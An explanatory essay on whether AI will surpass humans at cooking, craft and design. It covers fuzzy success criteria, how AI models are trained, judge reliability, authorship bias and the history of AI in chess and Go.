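# Will AI surpass humans at cooking, craft, design and other work with fuzzy standards of success?

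## What makes a standard of success fuzzy?

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs beat the best human players at chess and Go, and recent AI models have improved especially in mathematics and programming. In those fields a machine can check the result, such as whether a king is in checkmate or software passes its tests. Cooking, furniture making, graphic design and fiction have no such check. People still tell good work from bad by tasting, sitting, looking and reading, often with great confidence, but they do not always agree. Whether AI will surpass humans in this kind of work depends a good deal on what the work lacks that would make such a check possible, and it can lack several different things.

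The rules of chess define winning in advance, so a short program can check whether a final position is checkmate and return the same answer every time. There is no equivalent test for a pot of soup. One guest finds it perfect, another finds it salty, and a third likes it but would not order it again. Some failures are obvious, such as burnt onions or a raw potato, but soups without them still vary widely in quality, and no rulebook settles which are better.

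A *success criterion* is the standard by which an attempt at a task counts as good or bad. A *verifier* is whatever checks the attempt. Here the word covers programs, trained models and people, as it does in the blog post *Rethinking Verifiability*, so a guest tasting soup is a verifier. A task is *verifiable* when its results can be checked quickly, cheaply and reliably, which usually means by a program. A success criterion is *fuzzy* when no agreed procedure can apply it. Fuzziness is separate from difficulty. A hard theorem may take decades to prove and seconds to check, while almost anyone can make a soup, even though there is no agreed procedure for judging how good it is.

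### Four sources of fuzziness

The post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens, because hard-to-verify tasks, like non-ravens, have little in common. Four sources of fuzziness matter most for cooking, craft and design, and discussions of AI often don't distinguish between them.

A standard can be fuzzy because the result takes years to appear, even when the criterion itself is clear. A chair can look sound when it leaves the workshop and come loose in its fifth winter, after dry indoor air has shrunk the rungs in their sockets. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose but which would take years to test. Makers can sometimes shorten the wait. A test rig can press a weight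 onto a chair seat many thousands of times in a few days, but it doesn't reproduce all the conditions of real use, such as a damp cellar or a teenager tipping back on two legs.

Flavour is fuzzy for another reason. A chemist can measure the salt and acid in a soup, but whether it tastes good depends on how people respond when they eat it, so the verifier has to be a person or something that predicts people's responses. Such testing is expensive, but it can give definite results about the people tested, such as that 140 of 200 diners preferred the soup with lemon to the one without. Those diners are also much less likely to be wrong about whether they enjoyed the soup than about whether a chair will last. This difference is easy to miss in writing about AI. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on handing AI safety research over to AI, defines fuzzy tasks as those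 that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The second part of that definition fits judging a research claim or a diet far better than judging the taste of a soup.

A standard can also be fuzzy because competent judges disagree. Shown a new logo, one experienced designer might admire its restraint, another might complain that it blurs at the size of a phone icon, and a third might think it looks like a bank's. All three may be right about what they see but weigh it differently. Asking a hundred more designers would measure the split more exactly, but it wouldn't produce a verdict unless somebody decided whose opinions count and how to combine them. The AI company Anthropic faced this problem when building TASTE, a test of how well models judge research proposals. Its researchers had to use human judgement as the ground truth, but people often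 disagreed, so they concentrated on cases where people agree. That makes the test usable, but it gives less weight to contested proposals, where taste arguably matters most.

The standard can also change as new work appears. In 1926 Agatha Christie published a detective novel whose narrator turns out to be the murderer. Readers were astonished, and some felt cheated. A novelist who used the same trick today would get less credit, because Christie's book changed what counts as a surprise. In chess, by contrast, even a brilliant game leaves the definition of checkmate unchanged. When a standard changes, a verifier built from past judgements gradually becomes less accurate. Success speeds this up, because a style that everyone can produce no longer makes anyone's work stand out.

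These differences matter because the remedies differ. For the chair, the remedy is to wait or run a good accelerated test, and for the soup, it is to ask more diners. Money alone will not make designers agree about a logo, and judgements about style have to be renewed constantly. A reader commenting on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* makes the reasonable guess that AI will take over tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks.

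Here is how six tasks fare on the four dimensions. (A dovetail joint locks two boards together at a corner with interlocking wedge shapes, as at the front of a well-made drawer.)

| Task | Does quality take long to show? | Does it lie in people's responses? | Do competent judges disagree? | Does the standard move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at chess | No, the game settles it | No | No | No |
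| Formal proof | No, a proof checker settles it | No | No | No |
| Soufflé | No, minutes | Yes | Somewhat | Slowly |
| Dovetail joint | Fit at once, durability over decades | A little, in its looks | Rarely | Hardly |
| Logo | Partly, recognition takes years | Yes | Often | Yes, with fashion |
| Novel | Often decades | Yes | Often | Yes, with each notable book |

The entries are rough judgements, and they depend on the question asked. Mathematicians argue about which proofs are elegant, for example. The dovetail joint is the surprising entry, because dovetailing is traditional handwork and yet its standard is nearly as clear as that of a proof. A gap shows when the maker holds the corner up to a window. If joinery is hard for machines, a fuzzy standard is not the main reason.

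### Crisp and fuzzy parts of the same task

Most real tasks combine standards we can measure with standards that depend on people's judgment. A soufflé must rise, set in the middle without drying out, and stay up until it reaches the table, all of which we can check with a ruler, a thermometer and a clock. It must also please the people who eat it, and it could pass all those checks and still be bland.

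Software is similar, although people usually class it as verifiable work. Tests can show that a change to a program does what its author intended, but they are much less useful for judging whether the change will be easy to maintain. *benchmarking real work*, a May 2026 post on testing AI with engineers' own tasks, treats fuzziness as a matter of degree and attributes it either to an unclear goal or to difficulty checking whether a clear goal has been met. One engineer replied with questions that matter to people who keep services running, such as whether the new code will survive later changes and whether it will cause urgent problems at night.

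The post also argues that fuzzy tasks are hard to grade and so tend to be left out of benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models. Long stretches of human software work are probably fuzzier than benchmark tasks of the same length, and if so, the scores overstate what models can do on the job. The post offers little direct evidence, reporting only that models seem to do worse on manually graded tasks, which it calls anecdotal. Even without that evidence, it is plausible that benchmarks underrepresent fuzzy tasks, and the effect should be stronger in cooking or design, where a program can grade less of the work.

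### Well-defined, ill-structured and wicked problems

The distinction is about as old as the field of AI. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field, set out one side of the distinction in his 1956 paper *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*. He called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions that confirms any correct one in a finite number of steps. If a solution is wrong, the test may reject it or run forever.

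This lets us treat problem solving as running a function backwards. Suppose a function *f* tests a candidate *n* and returns a result. Solving the problem means finding an *n* for which *f*(*n*) = *r*, where *r* is the desired result. For example, if *f* returns 1 for a valid proof of some theorem and 0 for anything else, the task is to find an *n* with *f*(*n*) = 1. A machine can do this without any understanding by trying the candidates in order. Some of the computations may never finish, so it gives each one a limited number of steps and comes back later with more. If a solution exists, the machine will eventually find it.

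The drawback is that "eventually" may be a very long time. McCarthy likened the procedure to hunting for a proof by checking every possible English essay. He also saw that such a search has no notion of partial success, and that knowing when one is close helps a great deal. A pass-or-fail test doesn't provide that information. In the paper's last remark, McCarthy concedes that not every worthwhile problem is well-defined. His example is a problem with "more or less satisfactory answers" and no way to decide in reasonable time whether the one in hand can be improved. The soup fits this description fairly well. In a draft *Commentary on "The inversion ..."* (1982), McCarthy recalled that he wrote the paper in the summer of 1952 and that its methods used no common-sense or specialist knowledge. He said the idea had not seemed promising even then.

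Herbert Simon, who worked on economics and psychology as well as AI, came at the matter from the other end. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, began with a list of what a well-structured problem needs. The first item is a definite criterion for testing solutions together with a mechanical process for applying it. Others concern the solver's picture of the problem: it must cover every state and move that might come up, predict the effects of actions accurately, and need only a practicable amount of computation. Simon then argued that even chess falls short. A best move exists in principle, but no player can compute it, so players and programs fall back on estimates of how good a position is. (The result of the game stays perfectly crisp, of course. It is the quality of the single move that is hard to know.)

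Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem was designing a house. The architect starts with a family size and a budget but no definite test of success. The work becomes manageable because it breaks into parts, such as a floor plan, a structure and a heating system. Designing the heating means keeping the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is five below zero outside, which is close to an arithmetic problem. In Simon's phrase, the problem is "well structured in the small" but ill structured as a whole. He found the same pattern in an account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship, with some fourteen departments each working on a fairly clear piece. He concluded that the boundary between the two types of problem is vague, and that AI would need no fundamentally new mechanisms to solve ill-structured ones.

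Simon's account of how people produce designs is persuasive, but it explains less about who judges them. He acknowledged that parts that pass their own tests can still conflict, and at the Admiralty people resolved these conflicts at a round-table conference by choosing which requirement to sacrifice. Similarly, a specification for a house's heating doesn't determine whether the house is pleasant to live in. Dividing up a fuzzy task can turn much of it into tasks with clear standards, but part of it stays fuzzy, and in fields like cooking, craft and design that part is often what the customer is paying for.

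Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, were more pessimistic. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, also published in 1973, they described "wicked" problems, such as where to run a motorway or how to reduce crime. A wicked problem has no definitive statement and no point at which the work is finished. Its solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, and no test of them is final because their consequences keep spreading. Nor can a city build a motorway as an experiment and then undo its effects. They contrasted these with "tame" problems, such as finding checkmate in five moves.

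By this standard the soup is fairly tame. Nobody can prove it good, but the cook can make it again tomorrow with less salt, having lost only some vegetables. Logos and short stories are also easy to redo. Repeated attempts matter for machines, which learn from large numbers of them. Most of the work considered here falls somewhere between the theorem and the motorway, because it is hard to prove good but easy to try again. AI researchers now often use plainer words for the two ends. The safety researcher Jan Leike titled a November 2024 post in *Musings on the Alignment Problem* "Crisp and fuzzy tasks".

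### How present AI models learn

The distinction matters in practice because of how developers make AI models. A model is a very large network of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, developers give it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, most of them originally made by people, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers whenever the model's output is off. With text, the model is trained to predict what comes next. A model that gets good at this can write a plausible soup recipe, but the training doesn't favour an excellent recipe over a typical one. Some of the examples now come from AI models. Anthropic (2026) lists synthetic data generated by other models among the training material for Claude Opus 5.5, its leading model of September 2026, alongside public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and user data.

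Developers then refine the model. Much of this second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and is adjusted to score higher. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two prominent forms. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with the known one or run the code. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs that people prefer. People can't rate millions of attempts, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score people would give.

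A success criterion has to become a number before a model can learn from it, and for fuzzy work that number is a prediction of somebody's opinion. Many researchers think this explains why AI has advanced so unevenly. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives the standard account, that training with verifiable rewards favours tasks where good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) offers evidence on whether skill gained on verifiable tasks carries over to tasks that can't be checked this way. The researchers kept the training recipe fixed and varied the source of the reward and the prompts, which ranged from mathematics to open-ended chat. Models trained with a verifier stayed weak at open-ended conversation whichever prompts they practised on. Models improved at it only when trained with a reward model, and they improved more when the prompts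 were more open-ended. Mixing chat prompts with verifiable ones under a single reward model kept the gains in mathematics and added most of the gains in conversation. In this experiment, practice on checkable problems did not replace the need for a way to judge taste, though the experiment covered only one training recipe and conversation is very different from cooking.

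## What would count as being better than humans when judges disagree?

The claim that AI cooks or designs "better than humans" doesn't specify which humans or who is judging. Neither question matters much in chess, but with a soup or a logo, one person can call the AI superhuman and another can call it mediocre based on the same results, without either being wrong.

### Better than which humans?

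Researchers who define levels of AI ability compare AI with very different groups of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for testing how close AI has come to general human ability, uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as its baseline. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly the level of the median human and reserves "superintelligence" for systems that are superhuman at virtually everything people do. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a superintelligence to beat groups of experts by a margin too large to be due to chance. For a cook, the lowest of these standards means being able to make a decent weeknight pasta, and the highest means being able to outcook the whole kitchen of a famous restaurant.

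The best-known scale, from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023), rates AI performance against percentiles of skilled adults. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" at least the 90th and "Exceptional" at least the 99th, while "Superhuman" means better than all humans. The percentiles cover only people who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would leave out anyone who isn't fluent in English.

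Even with a careful scale, it is easy to switch comparison groups by mistake. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" because it made better pictures than most people can draw. But most people can hardly draw, and by the paper's own rule it should have been compared with people who can. DALL-E 2 sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, so it would probably have scored lower against working illustrators.

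*Superhuman performance* here means performance above that of the best humans by a stated measure. Beating amateurs or typical professionals is a weaker result, though headlines often call it superhuman too. Whether the best humans include dead ones depends on the kind of work. Diners can only eat food cooked by living chefs, so a machine cook competes only with them, but a new novel competes with every book still in print, including *Middlemarch*.

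A comparison between AI and humans also depends on whether the humans may use tools. Morris and colleagues leave this open and suggest that the answer depends on the task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for instance, it makes more sense to compare it with a person driving a modern car with safety aids than with a person driving an old one. In design, people who work without AI are already hard to find. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 freelance creative professionals in November 2025, and only one reported using no AI in their creative process. An AI system might beat every designer working without AI and still lose to a good designer who uses the same system.

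### The public, the experts and the test of time

Work can be judged by what the public prefers blind (without knowing who made it), by what experts prefer, or by what lasts, meaning what people still want decades later. These standards can rank the same work differently. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly and got mixed reviews after it appeared in 1851, and its reputation as a great novel dates from the 1920s. Blind public preference is the easiest of the three to measure. Nobody can yet tell whether fiction by present AI models will last, because even the oldest of it is only a few years old.

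David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) made the classic case for trusting experts. He thought that when the gap in quality is large, people don't really believe that disputes about taste are pointless, which was the view he started from. That view holds that a feeling refers to nothing outside itself and so can't be false. To explain how one person's taste could be better than another's, Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them, but when the cask is empty, somebody finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

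So Hume thought that taste is partly an ability to notice what is really there, and that some people have more of it. He listed five marks of a good judge: strong sense, delicacy (the ability to notice small ingredients), practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. The joint verdict of such judges is "the true standard of taste and beauty". Hume didn't expect them to agree about everything. He wrote that a reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that no standard could show any of these preferences to be wrong. On this view, good designers may disagree about a logo without any of them being at fault.

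A common objection is that the argument is circular, because we need good judges to identify good works but seem to need good works to identify good judges. Hume saw the difficulty and asked, "But where are such critics to be found?" He answered that whether somebody has good sense or is free of prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. That works reasonably well for practice, since we can find out how many novels a critic has read. It works less well for delicacy, which Hume thought was best tested by appeal to models that many nations and ages had admired. The critics' authority then depends on the test of time, which is little help with a new kind of work.

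One of Hume's examples has aged badly. He thought calling John Bunyan the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* still has many readers, while few people now read Addison for pleasure.

Still, the story of the key suggests that researchers can test judges without knowing which works are good. They can check whether judges notice real differences and whether they give the same answer when shown the same work again.

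### How comparisons become ratings

People use scores out of ten differently. *Wine Stars and Bars*, a paper on combining wine critics' opinions, describes how a judge who uses a wide range of scores influences the total more than one who uses a narrow range. Suppose one judge gives two dishes 2 and 10, and two other judges each give them 7 and 6. The first dish loses 16 to 22, although two of the three judges preferred it.

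Many studies therefore show judges two pieces of work and ask which is better. The share of comparisons that a maker wins is its *win rate*. To turn many such results into one rating per maker, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If maker A has rating *a* and maker B has rating *b*, the model gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

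This is the logistic function of the difference in ratings. Equal ratings give each maker a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the leader 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. A computer searches for the set of ratings that makes the observed results most probable. Only differences count, so adding 10 to everyone's rating leaves these chances the same.

The model also lets us compare makers whose work has never been judged side by side. If A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats C in 73%, A's score is 1 point above B's and B's is 1 point above C's. A therefore leads C by 2 points and should win 88% of their comparisons. Chess ratings use the same curve on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Developers also train many reward models with this formula, so what follows about noisy judges applies to training as well as testing.

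### What a 66% win rate can mean

Suppose that AI dishes are truly better than a chef's in 90% of pairs, but the difference is hard to taste and judges pick the better dish only 70% of the time. The AI wins when its dish is better and the judge gets it right, or when its dish is worse and the judge gets it wrong:

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66

The AI's dish was better nine times out of ten, but its observed win rate is 66%, which suggests only a modest lead.

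Suppose instead that judges make no errors, and for any pair of dishes 66% of people firmly prefer the AI's while 34% prefer the chef's. The win rate is again 66%, but here a third of diners would be right to keep going to the chef.

Giving the same judge the same pair twice, without saying so, separates the two cases. A noisy judge gives the same answer both times with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while a judge with firm tastes always does. Asking more people doesn't easily separate them, because if three judges taste each pair and the majority decides, the win rate rises to about 73% in both cases.

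| | Noisy judges, AI better in 90% of pairs | Firm tastes, 66% prefer the AI's dish |
|---|---|---|
| AI win rate with one judge per pair | 66% | 66% |
| AI win rate with a majority of three | 73% | 73% |
| Same judge repeats the same choice | 58% | 100% |

The repeat test detects only errors that vary from one trial to the next. A judge who is always swayed by extra salt will give the same answer every time, so the test can't distinguish a steady bias from a firm taste.

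Judges' errors also limit the win rate. If judges are right 70% of the time, even an AI whose dish was better in every pair would win only 70% of comparisons. That is a lead of about 150 points on the chess rating scale, where the best programs are several hundred points ahead of the best players. Real judges are right more often when the difference is large, so the limit isn't fixed at 70%, but a huge lead in cooking or design could still look small in the data.

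### Majorities that run in a circle

A rating puts all makers on a single line from worst to best. Majority opinion doesn't always fit on one. Imagine three judges and three dishes:

- Ana prefers the risotto to the curry, and the curry to the pie.
- Ben prefers the curry to the pie, and the pie to the risotto.
- Chloe prefers the pie to the risotto, and the risotto to the curry.

Each of the three judges ranks the dishes consistently, yet the risotto beats the curry, the curry beats the pie, and the pie beats the risotto, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three dishes the same rating and predict an even split in every pair, although every pair actually splits two to one.

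If an AI had made the curry and two chefs had made the pie and the risotto, the AI would beat the pie, which is the better human dish by majority vote, but lose to the risotto. Whether AI has "beaten the best human" would then depend on which chef competed. Cycles are less likely when judges largely agree, so they are a bigger worry for novels than for dovetail joints.

### How reliable are professional judges?

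Robert Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, applied the repeat test to wine experts. From 2005 to 2008, each panel of four judges received 30 wines, with three samples from the same bottle mixed in. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year. Only about 10% kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from Bronze to Gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about those they liked.

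A follow-up study, Hodgson's *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (2009), found that winning Gold at one competition did not help predict whether a wine would win Gold at another. Practice, one of Hume's five marks, doesn't seem to make judges consistent. *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* applied a formal test of consistency to results from a major competition. Few judges passed, and many who failed had long careers in the wine trade.

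These results suggest that when experts disagree about which of two good things is better, some of the disagreement is noise. That is a reason to be wary of single verdicts, but it doesn't show that wine quality is imaginary. Tasting thirty wines in a row is hard, and a judge might do much better comparing two glasses over dinner. Averages over many judges are also steadier than any one score.

In a design benchmark from June 2026, by contrast, Hopkins and colleagues treat disagreement mostly as information about taste. They recruited 28 professionals from 13 countries through Contra, a network of freelance creatives, to judge AI-generated work in five fields: landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. Each field had three stages, from early ideas through a mockup to final corrections. Four AI models responded to each prompt, and the judges compared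 every possible pair of outputs with the models' names hidden. The judges also rated each output from 1 to 5 on whether it followed the prompt, whether a professional could use it and how good it looked, and gave reasons in their own words. The researchers collected about 15,000 judgements and used a Bradley–Terry model to turn the paired choices into ratings.

Judges agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about how good it looked. They tended to agree about clear faults, such as illegible text or a layout with no visible order. When outputs had no such faults, their choices depended more on personal preference. One judge found an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap. Hodgson's wine judges were also more consistent about what was bad than about what was good.

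Agreement among judges also changed with the stage of the work. Hopkins and colleagues measured it with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For advertising images, agreement rose from 0.35 at the ideas stage to 0.55 at the final stage, as judges' comments turned to checkable matters like typography. For landing pages, it fell from 0.48 to 0.33, because by the end all four models were producing pages that worked and judges were choosing by taste. Claude Opus 4.6 led on landing pages at the ideas stage, winning 80% of its comparisons, but Gemini 3.1 led at the mockup stage with 69%.

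The paper concludes that developers should make models reliable where professionals agree and easy to steer where they disagree. This is sensible advice, but the benchmark can't show how much of the disagreement is taste. Each judge compared each pair only once, so we can't tell a designer with firm preferences from one who would choose differently on another day. The judges' written reasons help a little, though people can give reasons even for a choice that was nearly random. Each field also had only about five judges. The benchmark contains no human work, so it ranks AI models against each other but doesn't show how they compare with designers.

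### Does it matter who made it?

The judges discussed so far did not know who made the work, but knowing changes judges' opinions. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4, a leading model when they began in 2024, write its own versions of 30 passages from the English translation. Then they asked 556 people which passage in each pair better matched the intended style, such as Cockney or a sonnet.

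People chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% when the labels were swapped so that GPT-4's text carried Queneau's name. Depending on the labels, the same texts could support the conclusion that AI had beaten a celebrated French writer or that the two were about level. Thirteen AI models also judged the same pairs, and swapping the labels moved their choices by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people. This is a problem for anyone who uses models as judges and lets them see who wrote what.

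Other experiments have found smaller effects or none. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, found no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories when they told readers that AI was involved. Their later paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, covers 16 experiments with 27,491 people and found that readers rated writing lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped, largely because it seemed less authentic. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Berg's business school. Describing the AI in more human terms, or the work as a collaboration, didn't reliably shrink the drop.

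In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave each of 254 people one of two very short stories by an AI model and varied only the author line. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with a human author's name and 4.52 with an AI's, a difference that could easily be chance. This is only weak evidence against a penalty for AI authorship, because the drop of about 4% is close to the 6.2% in the larger set of experiments, and the study was too small to detect an effect of that size. Readers who saw a human's name guessed that the story took about 148 minutes to write, while those who saw an AI's guessed about 6. People who imagined more work tended to enjoy the story more.

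For pictures, the meta-analysis *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* pooled dozens of experiments and found that an AI label had small negative effects on perception and emotion, and a moderate negative effect on how meaningful people found the art. Some of the conflicting results may come from how people were asked. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues suggest in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* that it matters whether people compare works side by side or see them one at a time. That would fit the larger effect among Queneau's readers, who saw both labels at once.

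Hiding the labels doesn't stop people from guessing whether AI made something. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell which of 50 pictures were AI-generated, and then named a favourite. The median score was 60%, not much better than guessing. After adjusting for how readily each person said "human", people who chose a picture as their favourite were 22.1 percentage points more likely than others to call it human-made. The two most popular favourites were AI-generated. It is unclear from the data whether people like a picture more because they think a person made it, or decide that a person made it because they like it. If beliefs about the maker often affect how much people like a picture, even a blind test partly measures those beliefs.

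Whether this counts as bias depends on what the judges are asked. Haverals and Martin asked which passage better matched a style, and the author's name has no bearing on that, so the shift they found was an error. Hume would have agreed, since he wanted critics to consider only the object in front of them. It is harder to set the author aside when judging a memoir of an illness. Readers value it partly as the testimony of someone who was ill, so one made up by a model lacks something they wanted, even if every sentence is the same. Effort can matter similarly, as when a buyer pays more for a bowl because somebody shaped it by hand.

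A blind tasting can show whether tasters prefer an AI's soup, but not whether they would still choose it if they knew an AI had made it. Researchers need honest labels to test that, and the result may change over time. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran their experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, when AI writing was still new to most readers, and they leave open whether the penalty for writing labelled as AI-generated will persist, shrink or reverse as such writing becomes common.

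## How did AI pass humans at games, and what did games provide?

Games were a natural place to compare machines with people because knowing that a chess player is a program doesn't change who won, whereas knowing who made a soup can change how much people enjoy it. AI developers have used games for this comparison since the 1950s. Early programs relied on rules written by experts. Later ones learned their skill from practice, which makes their methods more relevant to cooking and design.

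### From search to self-play

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves by searching through about 200 million positions a second. For each move it could make, it considered the possible replies, then the replies to those, and so on for many moves. It scored the position at the end of each sequence with a formula that weighed factors such as captured pieces and the safety of the king. Its engineers had built the formula with help from grandmasters. Deep Blue then worked backwards from the scores, assuming that each side would play its best move.

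This approach didn't work in Go. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 250, so looking ahead two moves for each side means checking about 1.5 million sequences of moves in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Programmers also had no good formula for scoring an unfinished game of Go. Strong players could see that a group of stones was weak or that a corner was promising, but they couldn't turn that judgement into rules.

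AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the judgement instead. Its developers first trained a neural network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. The program then played against versions of itself and adjusted the network to win more often. A second network learned from those games to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead as Deep Blue had, but it used the first network to pick out promising moves and the second to evaluate the positions they led to.

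AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Between the two matches, an expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) described AlphaGo as the first clear hybrid of deep learning and search. The expert thought it was a more significant advance in AI than Deep Blue, although Deep Blue still had the better result because it had beaten the best human.

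Experts judge a half-finished game of Go much as they judge a half-finished logo, by feel, and they struggle to explain how. Programs learned to judge Go positions anyway, because every game ended with a result that showed which judgements had been right. So if a designer can't explain her taste, that alone is not much reason to think a machine can't acquire it. A bigger obstacle is that design work has no final result to show which judgements were right.

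In October 2017, DeepMind presented a version of AlphaGo that had learned without any human games. Two months later, it presented AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, starting with only the rules of each game.

### The self-play loop

AlphaZero has one network, which takes a position and produces two things. One is a probability *p* for each legal move, and the other is an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At first the network's numbers are random and it plays nonsense. Training then repeats these steps:

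1. Before each move, the program searches ahead, usually for about 800 simulated lines of play, using the network's probabilities and estimates to decide where to look. The moves it explores most often become a new set of probabilities, *π*.
2. It picks a move according to *π*, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
3. The rules give the result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
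4. An algorithm adjusts the network so that, for the positions in the game, *v* moves closer to *z* and *p* moves closer to *π*.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Apart from a small term that discourages extreme values in the network, the error that step 4 reduces is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

where the sum runs over the legal moves. The left-hand part is large when the network was wrong about who would win. The right-hand part is large when it gave a low probability to a move that the search favoured.

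The loop works because searching finds better moves than the network first predicts. The network learns to predict the moves the search would find, and the next search starts from those better predictions. The results of the games then correct errors that the search and the network share. The opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so the games never become too easy or too hard.

Self-play needs a simulator, meaning a program that reproduces the task accurately enough to practise on. For chess, the program only has to apply the rules. Self-play also needs a score that nobody disputes, and attempts so quick that the learner can make millions of them. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. A person playing one-hour games for eight hours a day would need about 15,000 years to play as many.

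StarCraft II and Dota 2, two video games with professional leagues, were harder because players see only part of the map and make thousands of decisions in a game. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned StarCraft II, started by imitating human games because random play rarely finds a sensible strategy. It then practised against a league of other versions of itself, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the rest. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 by self-play from scratch and beat the world champions in April 2019, after ten months of training that amounted to about 45,000 years of play. A win comes only at the end of a game that lasts most of an hour, so its developers also rewarded smaller successes, such as collecting gold. Both systems had limits that Deep Blue didn't. OpenAI Five, for instance, could play with only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

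Even a superhuman program can have weaknesses. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat one of the strongest Go programs in 14 of 15 games with an odd encircling strategy that a good human player would have seen coming.

### How long did it take?

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, uses ratings to date when chess programs passed the best humans. A 1957 program was rated about 800, a beginner's level, and the best program passed the best human rating 49 years later, in 2006. That date is nine years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

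How long AI took to pass humans at chess depends heavily on the starting point. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the record begins in 1984 with a program rated 1631, slightly better than an average player, and programs pass the level of human champions by 2005, 21 years later.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) found that Go programs were already better than beginners by 1987 and reached the top in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. That took more than 30 years, but programs were as good as strong amateurs by about 2011, so going from there to the top took only roughly six.

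Grace's argument for 2017 uses the same reasoning as the Bradley–Terry model. The self-play version from October won 89 of 100 games against the version that had won all three of its games against Ke Jie in May. If the May version could have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie over the long run, the October version should win more than half of its games against him.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
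| Beginner to champion | 49 years (1957–2006) | More than 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| Amateur to champion | About 21 years (1984–2005) | About 6 years (2011–2017) |
| Champion to clearly beyond | 11 years for a lead of about 600 points (2006–2017) | 5 months for a gain of about 360 points (May to October 2017) |

The 360-point rating difference in Go corresponds to winning 89% of games. Chess programs, which still relied mostly on search and hand-built formulas, gained about 47 points a year between 2006 and 2020. At that pace, gaining 360 points would have taken nearly eight years. The comparison is rough because a lead over another program doesn't always translate into the same lead over people.

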